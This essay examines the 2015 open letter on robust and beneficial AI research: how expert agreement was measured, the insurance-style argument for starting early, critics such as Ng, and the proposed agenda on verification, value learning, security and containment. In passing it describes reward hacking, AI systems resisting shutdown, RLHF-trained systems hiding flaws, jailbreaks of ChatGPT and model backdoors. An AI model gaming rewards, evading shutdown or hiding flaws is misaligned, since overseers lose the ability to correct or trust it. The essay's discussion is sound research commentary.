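# The Expert Case for Research on Robust and Beneficial AI, and the Research Directions Proposed

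## What the claim says and how expert agreement can be shown

Research on robust and beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, and how to make their effects on society good. Computer scientists do much of the work, in areas such as machine learning, software verification and computer security, but economists, lawyers and philosophers also contribute. The research covers both systems already in use, such as self-driving cars, and possible future systems that would surpass people at most mental tasks.

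The phrase comes from *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Leading AI researchers signed it in January 2015. In its closing sentence, they call this research "both important and timely" and say there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

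That sentence makes three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting another. The first is that the research is important, meaning that a great deal depends on how AI systems behave and that research could change their behavior. The second is that the research is timely, meaning that it should start now rather than in thirty years, perhaps because it will take a long time or because AI is moving fast. The third is that the science is advanced enough to offer research directions worth pursuing. An important and urgent problem may not meet that condition. For example, a physician in the London plague of 1665 had very little to try without a theory of germs.

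A signatory could believe all three without thinking that machines will soon outstrip people, or that disaster is likely. The three claims also do not imply that the research will succeed in time, or that research alone would be enough.

### Robust, beneficial, aligned

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the basic terms. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda that accompanied the letter, takes this example from a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The designer instructs the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can also empty its own container. Its best strategy is therefore to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and sucking it up again.

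The instruction "clean up as much dirt as possible" is the machine's specification, which defines the behaviour wanted from it. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, or as Russell and colleagues put it, "Did I build the system right?" The dirt-dumping machine could pass verification, and an engineer might even prove that no other behaviour collects more dirt. But it lacks validity, meaning that a system meets its specification without unwanted behaviour ("Did I build the right system?"). Russell and colleagues would rewrite the requirement to be about how clean the floor is. They also point out that nobody can prove whether a specification is good, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

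Alignment means making a system's behaviour and goals match what people intend. For example, if an owner wants a clean floor but the cleaning machine's goal is to collect dirt, the machine is misaligned, however well it works.

Suppose the designer fixes the goal. The machine is robust if it then cleans reliably, even in unfamiliar conditions, such as a house with thick rugs and a staircase where its makers never tested it, or under attack, such as when a stranger on the home network sends it false commands.

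Even a robust machine with the right goal may not be beneficial, because "beneficial" covers its effects on society. A cleaning machine might film every room and send the pictures to an advertiser, exactly as its maker intends, and large numbers of such machines might put cleaners out of work. The 2015 agenda includes privacy and unemployment for this reason. Russell and colleagues use "robust" more broadly, to mean that the benefits "are guaranteed", but separating reliability from good effects is clearer, because different people study them and a system can have either without the other.

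### Three kinds of evidence for agreement

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether the research is important, timely and feasible, so they look to what experts think. The three usual ways to find out are to collect signatures on a letter, to survey a defined population, and to invite experts to discuss the matter and write a report.

A count of signatures doesn't show what share of AI researchers agree with a letter. The Institute's page for the 2015 letter gives two totals, "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on a counter. Both include people from outside AI research, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and leave out researchers who read the letter and declined to sign or who never saw it. A list of signatures does show that particular people are willing to support a text publicly, so a few well-chosen names can refute the claim that no serious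 AI researcher cares about the subject.

Even then, it is hard to know what a signature means. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of a different and much more contentious letter, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and few claimed to agree with all or even most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Many had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

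This paper was written for a university course and was not peer reviewed, and its 37 respondents chose to answer, so it shows that such signatures exist but not how common they are. The 2015 letter called for much less than a pause, so its signatories are more likely to have meant what they signed. But if a text is so mild that almost nobody has a reason to refuse it, the signatures do little to distinguish people who hold the view strongly from people who have no objection to it.

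A survey has a known denominator because the researchers decide in advance whom to ask, but most people do not reply. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, list response rates of 7%, 15% and 25% for other surveys of scientists, the last from the leading survey on climate change. Their own survey took ten seconds to answer, and most invitations came from a colleague at the scientist's own institution. They asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About 34% replied, and 93.2% of those agreed.

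Two thirds of the 20,085 scientists surveyed did not respond. Agreement among the full group would be 32% if all of them disagreed and 98% if all of them agreed. The lower figure is not believable for a statement about COVID-19 and a virus, but common sense is less help on a question that divides a field. Non-response may also not be random. Agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through the survey and fell after a reminder, which implies that only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. Vickers and colleagues saw a similar dip in a survey of astrobiologists, though they do not yet claim a general pattern.

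Anyone polling experts also has to decide who counts as one. Vickers and colleagues warn that a poll restricted to close specialists may have very few participants, who may have selected themselves or talk mostly to each other. A broad poll avoids these problems but includes people who know less about the question.

The wording of a survey question matters as much as the sample, as a dispute from 2016 shows. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About two thirds answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni concluded that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had given the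 same answer himself, and he was plainly worried. Whatever one thinks of the danger, Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about it from a question about dates. In the terms of the 2015 claim, he used evidence about timeliness to deny importance.

Members of an invited group can argue for months, change their minds, and write down where they still disagree and why, which neither a letter nor a questionnaire allows. The weakness of this method is that the convener chooses the members, and people who find the topic silly are probably the least likely to accept. The groups' reports also tend to omit numbers, so a reader who sees the phrase "shared sense" cannot tell whether two members dissented or ten.

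Expert agreement shown by all three methods makes a stronger case than agreement shown by only one, provided that the methods draw on different people. Often the same people are counted more than once. The most important expert group before 2015 had 25 members, and at least eight of them are on the 2015 letter's list of prominent signatories, so the group's report and the letter partly reflect the same people's opinions.

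### From Good to the AAAI panel

The idea that AI might slip out of human control is much older than the letter. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one and set off an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition about control. Good still favored building the machine, and he opened the paper by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building one early.

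The AI research profession took up the question in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its published terms of reference, AAAI cited Good and asked the panel to respond to concerns about loss of human control. After months of discussion by email and phone, panellists met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs chose the place partly for that association, but they were careful to note that the biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

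Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions proposed outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But Horvitz and Selman also reported a shared sense that researchers should do more work on how to understand complex computer systems and check everything they might do, so that fewer outcomes come as a surprise. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one is.

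Most of the panel's reasons were ordinary ones that don't depend on any opinion about superintelligence. People were relying more on automation, and toolkits were giving developers outside the research community access to AI methods. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges asked for machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and for smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control. It also discussed criminals and hostile governments who might build learning into computer viruses. The chairs knew of no such case but advised research on defences before one appeared.

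On the three-part reading, the panel accepted that the research was important and named some directions, but saw little urgency. Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, which look back on the panel five years later, describe the general sentiment as careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". By then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress. Selman's main explanation was that computers were starting to see and hear, largely through deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Companies were also investing on a scale new to the field. He added that researchers had not predicted the advance in perception and that many had moved away from neural networks, which is a reason to trust experts less on dates than on current problems. There was "no consensus" about what to do. Selman favoured safeguards,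 such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program that monitors it.

Support for the research did not depend on agreement about the danger. Horvitz, who had co-written the sceptical report, later started a long-running successor, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces to the panel. Loss of control is among its topics. The next year he and Thomas Dietterich, another panellist and by then AAAI's president, called on computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future", in a passage that appears in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*. Etzioni, also a panellist, signed the 2015 letter and in 2016 argued in print that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat. These positions are compatible, but they mean that nobody can cite the letter's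 signatures as a count of experts who fear catastrophe.

### The warnings of 2014

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more capable than people could have extremely bad consequences if its makers failed to control it. He argued that work on the problem should begin well in advance because the problem was difficult. As Dafoe and Russell stress, he expressly did not claim that a breakthrough was near.

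The book reached far beyond philosophy. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter. The New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) later described its effect on the discussion as outsized and, in some people's view, "fear-mongering". In an interview at MIT in October 2014, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", suggested regulatory oversight, and compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", according to the University of Georgia AI Institute's newsletter (2015). Hawking had also publicly warned that superhuman AI could end the human race.

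Bostrom, Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers, and some AI researchers resented their tone. Etzioni complained to the online magazine Inverse that Musk invested heavily in AI while using "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field".

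## The 2015 open letter and its argument for starting early

Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, had circulated the letter to find common ground between the two sides of this quarrel.

### From San Juan to the letter

The letter came out of a conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which the Institute ran in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Roughly 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The organisers invited no reporters, and nobody could repeat a participant's statements without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, law and ethics, and whether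 an intelligence explosion is "science or fiction". Selman, whose 2009 panel had doubted that such an explosion would happen, spoke in that session alongside Bostrom and Musk.

The scientific organising committee's eleven members, who included Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Tegmark and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, were all among the letter's earliest signatories. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group, much of the research staff of an Oxford programme on future technology also attended the conference. The conference and the letter are therefore largely one piece of evidence about expert opinion, from people who already took the subject seriously. But Etzioni also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers best known for deep learning. None of these four is in the conference's group photograph, which suggests that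 the letter also had support from people who did not attend.

Russell drafted the four-paragraph letter and signed it first, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. In the first paragraph, the signatories describe two decades of work on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive and act in some environment, and list recent successes such as speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles. They expect progress to continue because once a technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and produces further improvements. They include an end to disease and poverty among the possible benefits, and refer to the possible harms only as "potential pitfalls".

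In the third paragraph, the signatories note that AI researchers had mostly developed techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and they recommend more work on making sure that the results are good for society. They cite the 2009 panel as a precedent, refer readers to the attached research agenda for examples, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the one-sentence closing paragraph, they describe this research as important, timely and possible today. The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence".

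*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on the Future of Life Institute's website on 11 January 2015. The Institute's page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, and its page about the January conference also has an October date, so these are probably the dates when the pages were posted to a new website. The letter had just over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers on the day of the announcement, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue and counted "nearly 7,000" signatures by press time. The Institute's page gives two later counts, "over 8,000" in its text and 11,251 on its counter.

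AI Magazine's editor noted that, by the time the issue went to press, the signatories included journalists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The early signatories are better evidence of expert support, because many held posts that depended on the respect of colleagues. Thomas Dietterich signed as president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi as president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which runs one of the field's main meetings. Facebook's head of AI research and Google's head of research signed too. Musk and Hawking also signed, as did five people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation devoted to the dangers of superintelligence.

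### What a signature committed people to

Some newspapers treated the letter as an alarm. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", but the signatories had made no such pledge and had asked for more research. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Institute, told Popular Science that the coverage alarmed her. She and her colleagues had wanted to show that AI researchers are responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Selman said that the letter was partly meant to calm the public and to draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. He said of a machine takeover that "it's not that big of a worry for us", and he thought the question was one for "a few people" to study, much as a handful of physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe.

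MIRI's researchers would have put it very differently, but they signed the same letter. A few weeks later, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of the start-up Vicarious, all of whom had signed, as experts who were not worried about superintelligence. The magazine also concluded that superintelligence was hardly "a serious research priority", but the interviewees were less dismissive than the headline. LeCun said that even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far off, people still need to think about it and design precautions, though he added that there was "quite a bit of time".

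So signing the letter committed a person to little more than wanting such research to expand, whatever they thought of superintelligence. Signatories did not have to support limits on AI development, promise to do the research themselves, or endorse every item in the attached agenda. Russell and colleagues later described the signatures as being "in support of the research priorities outlined here". That is somewhat stronger than the letter, which uses the agenda only as a source of examples.

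Some critics still called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest" the label and reply that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the effects of their work are good. By 2019, Etzioni had compared Musk and Hawking to machine-breaking weavers, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had said that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars. Russell replied that year, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that nobody thinks nuclear safety engineers are against electricity. He added that accidents destroy an industry's benefits, and that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

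The nuclear example is a good reply to Zuckerberg, but it also partly supports the critics. Public fear helped hold nuclear power back, and some AI researchers worried that the same would happen to their field. LeCun had warned in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, meaning that inflated expectations had led to collapses in support. A researcher could reasonably support everything in the letter and still dislike the publicity that came with Musk's name.

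### The home-insurance argument

In 2015, self-driving cars and trading software already existed, but nobody knew how to build machines that would surpass people at most mental tasks. Research on the safety of such machines therefore needed a defence that research on existing systems did not. Russell and colleagues give that defence in a single paragraph of the agenda.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, acknowledges that researchers disagree widely about whether very capable AI will arrive in the foreseeable future. But it says few would claim with great confidence that the chance is negligible, because confident claims of this kind have a bad record. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, arguably the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less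 than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge", and an American probe flew past Venus in 1962. The paper argues that if the chance of very capable AI is not negligible, a modest investment in making it robust is justified, just as a small chance of fire justifies a modest investment in home insurance.

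The argument is easier to examine as an inequality. Research is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that very capable AI causes some great loss if nobody does the research, r is the share of that probability which the research removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the research. Take p to be 1% and r to be one tenth. Their product is 0.001, so the research is worth doing at any cost up to 0.1% of the loss. For a loss of $1 trillion, the ceiling is $1 billion.

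The probability therefore counts as "non-negligible" when it exceeds C ÷ (r × L). For a programme costing $10 million, the sum Musk pledged that same month, and the same one-tenth reduction in the risk of a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is one in ten thousand. Someone can think catastrophe extremely unlikely and still put its probability above that threshold, which explains how LeCun and MIRI could recommend the same thing.

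But p is the product of two probabilities, the chance that very capable AI is built and the chance that it then causes the loss if the research isn't done. The stories about Rutherford and Woolley are relevant only to the first. If each chance is 10%, p is the 1% used above. Someone who kept the first at 10% but put the second at one in a million would get a p of one in ten million, and could turn down the $10 million programme without claiming that AI will fail. The insurance argument therefore depends on reasons to expect trouble, which Russell and colleagues give elsewhere in the agenda. One is that a system pursuing a task has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

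Two anecdotes are also a small sample, and Russell and colleagues picked them because the predictions failed. Other predictions of impossibility have held up so far, such as physicists' claim that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine. AI forecasts have often been too optimistic, and Popular Science observed that the field's most exciting applications always seemed to be 10 or 20 years away. The examples are good evidence against certainty, but they do little to support any particular probability. This only slightly weakens the argument, which requires only the absence of near-certainty.

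A more serious problem with the insurance comparison is that an insurer is contractually bound to pay if the house burns down, whereas research may fail. If the research has a one in five chance of cutting the risk in half, then r is one tenth on average, and the calculation works out as before. If nobody has any idea how to begin, r is close to zero, and even an enormous loss does not justify the spending. The argument therefore assumes that the research is tractable, meaning that work done now is likely to yield useful results. The letter's signatories assert this in their last clause about concrete research directions, but the insurance argument does not support it.

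In another respect, the comparison with insurance is too cautious. Insurance pays out after a fire but doesn't make one less likely, whereas successful research would reduce the chance of disaster, as rewiring a house reduces the chance of fire. Sensible people also pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If a $300,000 house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $300, but an owner who could not afford to rebuild may gladly pay $400. Anyone who feels the same way about a catastrophe for humanity would accept a cost somewhat above the ceiling in the inequality.

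If L is human extinction and a person sets its value high enough, almost any project with the slightest chance of helping satisfies the inequality, including projects that contradict each other, so the inequality no longer helps anyone choose. The word "modest" in the agenda is therefore important. The argument is convincing for a small research programme, but a large one would need real estimates of p and r and a comparison with other uses of the money.

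### Whether the work was premature

Reducing a risk can be worthwhile and still be better left for later. Suppose the research takes 20 years, and waiting 15 years to start would halve its cost because researchers would by then know what kind of system they were dealing with. The research would be finished in year 20 if it started now and in year 35 if it started later, so starting now helps only if AI arrives between those years.

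If 0.3 percentage points of the 1% risk fall in that period and the rest later, and r is still one tenth, starting early is worth 0.003 × 0.1 × L, or 0.03% of the loss. Starting early also costs an extra half of the budget, so it is worthwhile for budgets up to 0.06% of the loss, compared with 0.1% under the simple inequality. If AI is certainly more than 35 years away, starting early is worth nothing on these assumptions and waiting is better. The case for research "today" therefore depends on how uncertain the date is and how long the work takes, which the insurance argument leaves out.

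Andrew Ng was the best-known person to say that it was too early for this research. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview from about the end of February 2015, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might be a terrible problem in several hundred years, he said, but working on it now was not productive. *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* includes the same comparison and adds, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" As evidence that human-level AI was remote, Ng pointed to machine translation. English-to-Chinese systems had processed far more text than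 anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did, so he thought the field needed significantly different algorithms.

Ng's position was milder than the slogan. At a conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one (Fortune, 2016). He was also more worried about AI displacing workers than about AI turning evil, and the effect of automation on jobs is one of the short-term priorities in the 2015 agenda. His objection therefore applies only to the long-term research that the letter recommends.

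The usual reply is that a solution may take a long time to prepare. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written while he directed the Cambridge centre, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) conceded that human-level AI was probably decades away and possibly centuries. "But we need that time", he added, because the technical and social problems were hard and would get harder the longer people waited. Russell argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, since nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending huge sums on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe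 when they got there.

These replies do not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Russell guessed that it would take about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate. The economist Robin Hanson quotes that figure in his review *Russell's Human Compatible* and reads Russell as asking only for a few people to look into the problem. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most AI researchers at the San Juan conference guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060, although people who attend such a conference may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do. If the necessary research might take decades, either guess justifies starting early.

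The Rutherford story only partly supports Russell. The idea that refuted Rutherford came within a day, which shows that a field can change without warning. But Szilard did not demonstrate neutron-driven fission in uranium until March 1939, more than five years after the idea. Someone who prefers to wait could hope for a similar interval between the decisive idea in AI and a dangerous machine. That interval would be enough only if the safety research took less than five years, which nobody in 2015 could promise.

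The need for lead time is a good answer to the claim that AI is too far away to worry about, but Ng had also said, "I don't know how to productively work on that", and the asteroid example does not answer this objection. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know they would have to push it off course. In 2015 nobody could describe the machine they were supposed to make safe, and starting early does not help a researcher who has nothing to try. The only good reply to this objection is a list of specific problems that somebody could begin to work on, which Russell and colleagues set out to provide.

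## The research directions proposed in 2015

The list fills ten pages of AI Magazine. Russell and colleagues divide it into short-term problems, which concern systems that companies were already building in 2015, and long-term problems, which become pressing only if researchers build machines that surpass people at most mental tasks.

### Economics, law and ethics

Some of the short-term questions are for economists, such as which jobs machines will take over first and what will happen to the wages of the people who did them. Russell and colleagues want research on remedies such as retraining and a basic income. They also distinguish unemployment from leisure. Aristocrats once lived well without jobs, and many citizens of Qatar do so today, but people who lose their jobs often become unhappy and isolated, and nobody knows which policies would prevent this. Lawyers need to study liability,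 because even if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits. Ethicists and legislators are also needed to work out how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law and who is responsible when one kills, and what privacy means once machines can interpret phone calls and camera footage.

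### Verification

The rest of the agenda covers four areas of computer science, each addressing a different way that a system can fail: verification, validity, security against tampering by outsiders, and control, which is people's ability to correct a system once it is running. Russell and colleagues quote a 1994 warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless somebody has a credible way to make them safe. Etzioni, who co-wrote that warning, later became a prominent sceptic about superintelligence.

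A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a lift, φ might be that the cable holds and the door sensor works, and ψ that the lift never moves with its doors open. A proof covers every possible sequence of button presses, not just those somebody tested.

The agenda's main success story is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Its developers proved mathematically that it matches a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Russell and colleagues also cite HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, that built other high-assurance software with similar methods. They hoped that engineers would run AI on top of such software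 and then verify the AI itself, module by module. For example, if one module predicts what will happen and another chooses what to do, engineers could prove properties of each and combine the proofs. This plan does not suit the language models that companies went on to build, because each is one large neural network whose parts have no separate specifications.

For a kernel, φ describes a processor whose designers know how it works, but a robot operates in places, such as kitchens or streets, that its designer knows only partly. Engineers can sometimes avoid having to model these environments by proving that the robot acts correctly given what it knows, but that proof does not help when the robot's information is wrong.

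Learning makes verification harder still, because no programmer writes the rules that the finished system follows. Statistical learning theory offers bounds of a kind called "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule is wrong on no more than a share ε of new cases. In the simplest version, for a rule that fits all its training examples, the number of examples needed is

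m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

where H is the number of different rules that the system could have learned. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each could represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules, so ln H is about 22 million. A guarantee of at most 1% error, with 99% confidence, then takes about 2.2 billion examples. Russell and colleagues call the sample sizes prohibitive. They add that the bounds mostly assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, which is not true of a robot that moves to a new house.

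A different obstacle appears if an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove, in some formal logic T, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The system cannot use the natural argument for the successor's safety, which is that the successor will act only on a proof in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. The system would have to prove the second step inside T, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. The system could still approve a successor that used a weaker logic, but then each generation would reason more weakly than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

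Russell and colleagues left open whether anyone could overcome this. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, later argued for another limit on what a perfectly reliable system can do. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They find that no system can meet all three definitions. The definitions are very strict, though, and the result does not rule out a system that makes one false claim in a billion.

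Russell and colleagues also recommend research on the foundations of reasoning, which includes the successor problem. Other questions in this area are how a system should reason when it has too little computing time, when it is part of the world it is reasoning about, or when it is unsure what follows from its own beliefs. Four of the works they cite on these topics are technical reports that MIRI published in 2014, and the group working on the subject has remained small. This is probably mainly because the theory describes idealised agents that reason by explicit rules, while the systems that succeeded after 2015 were trained networks. Developers approve new models by testing them, so the Gödel problem has not yet hindered their work.

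### Validity and learning what people want

A machine with a correct verification theorem can still do harm in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, so the proof does not apply. Or the machine may meet the requirement ψ, but people dislike the result because ψ was the wrong requirement.

When a vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt and collects it again, the fault can depend on a false assumption in φ as well as on the requirement ψ. Suppose the designer assumed, as part of φ, that dirt reaches the floor only from people's shoes. If that were true, collecting the most dirt would amount to keeping the floor clean, and ψ would be harmless. ψ goes wrong only because the robot can empty its own container, which makes φ false. Russell and colleagues allow for this mixed case, which gives an engineer two possible repairs: lock the container so that φ holds again, or rewrite ψ to require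 a clean floor. Locking the container is easier, but φ would be false again if the robot knocked over a flowerpot.

Software engineers already knew that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. For powerful systems that work in many areas of life, Russell and colleagues doubt that anyone can write the specification ψ by hand. Their example is a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that covers an entire body of law. Nobody knows how to write one, and a literal version would work badly because legislators write for people who already share certain values and will apply the law flexibly. A reward signal is not a safe substitute because a sophisticated system may learn to manipulate it, which is one form of what researchers now call reward hacking.

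The agenda recommends machines that learn what people value, and its leading candidate method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward, and the machine searches for the behaviour that maximises it. The inverse method starts with someone's behaviour and infers what reward it would maximise. A machine that sees a man carry an umbrella on cloudy days could infer that he dislikes getting wet. Russell described the idea in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

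However, behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what people want. A woman who walks to work through the park may love trees or hate traffic, and a machine that guesses the wrong reason will choose the wrong flat for her. The method also assumes that people are rational or nearly so, and a machine that applied this assumption strictly would infer that a poor chess player wanted to lose.

Learning from human preferences has probably grown more than any other direction in the agenda, though mostly in a simpler form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that score well. AI companies use RLHF to turn language models into assistants. Because people judge the outputs directly, nobody has to infer what they want from their everyday behavior,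 such as a walk through the park. But people can only judge what they see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lang and colleagues that RLHF can lead a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

They also cite an argument for a method closer to Russell's original idea, the "assistance game". In this game, the machine tries to maximise the human's payoff without knowing exactly what it is, and learns about it while acting. The machine can therefore have reason to ask a question first, or to teach the human something. By contrast, RLHF as Garber and colleagues describe it separates learning the reward from choosing the actions.

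### Security and containment

Security researchers assume that somebody wants the system to fail. In the verification theorem's terms, an attacker tries to make φ false. The short-term part of the agenda is mostly about flaws in the ordinary software that AI runs on. Verified software and better hardware could prevent bugs like Heartbleed and Bash, which had recently alarmed the computer industry, and a DARPA programme called SAFE was designing hardware and software together. Russell and colleagues also expected AI to help both defenders and attackers. Some learning systems would detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable errors in code, and others would take part in attacks.

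The 2015 proposals contain much less about attacks on what a system has learned, which had become a serious problem by the time language models reached the public. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Although OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An attacker can also hide a "backdoor" in a model, so that a secret trigger changes its behaviour. Finding the backdoor without the trigger can be as hard as breaking a code.

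For the long term, Russell and colleagues suggested "containers", restricted environments for AI systems not yet known to behave safely. Security staff normally keep intruders out, but here they would also have to defend against the system inside. If no container can hold every possible system, they suggested designing a container and a system together, so that engineers can fit the restrictions to that system's strengths and weaknesses. They were unsure whether AI would make security easier or harder overall, but thought that cryptography gave some reason to expect defenders to have the advantage.

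In a paper with early versions from 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. The paper drew press coverage when a journal later published it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* objects to popular summaries that treated the paper as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. The argument uses a standard result from computability theory that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some particular thing. But an engineer does not need to decide this for every program, because she can refuse to run any program that she has not proved safe. She will then reject some harmless programs too, and for very capable systems she may have to reject all of them until the methods of proof improve.

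### Control and the off switch

Some control problems were already practical in 2015. A car that drives itself on the motorway must at some point hand control to a driver who may not be paying attention. Russell and colleagues ask how to design that handover and how to reserve human judgement for the decisions where it matters most.

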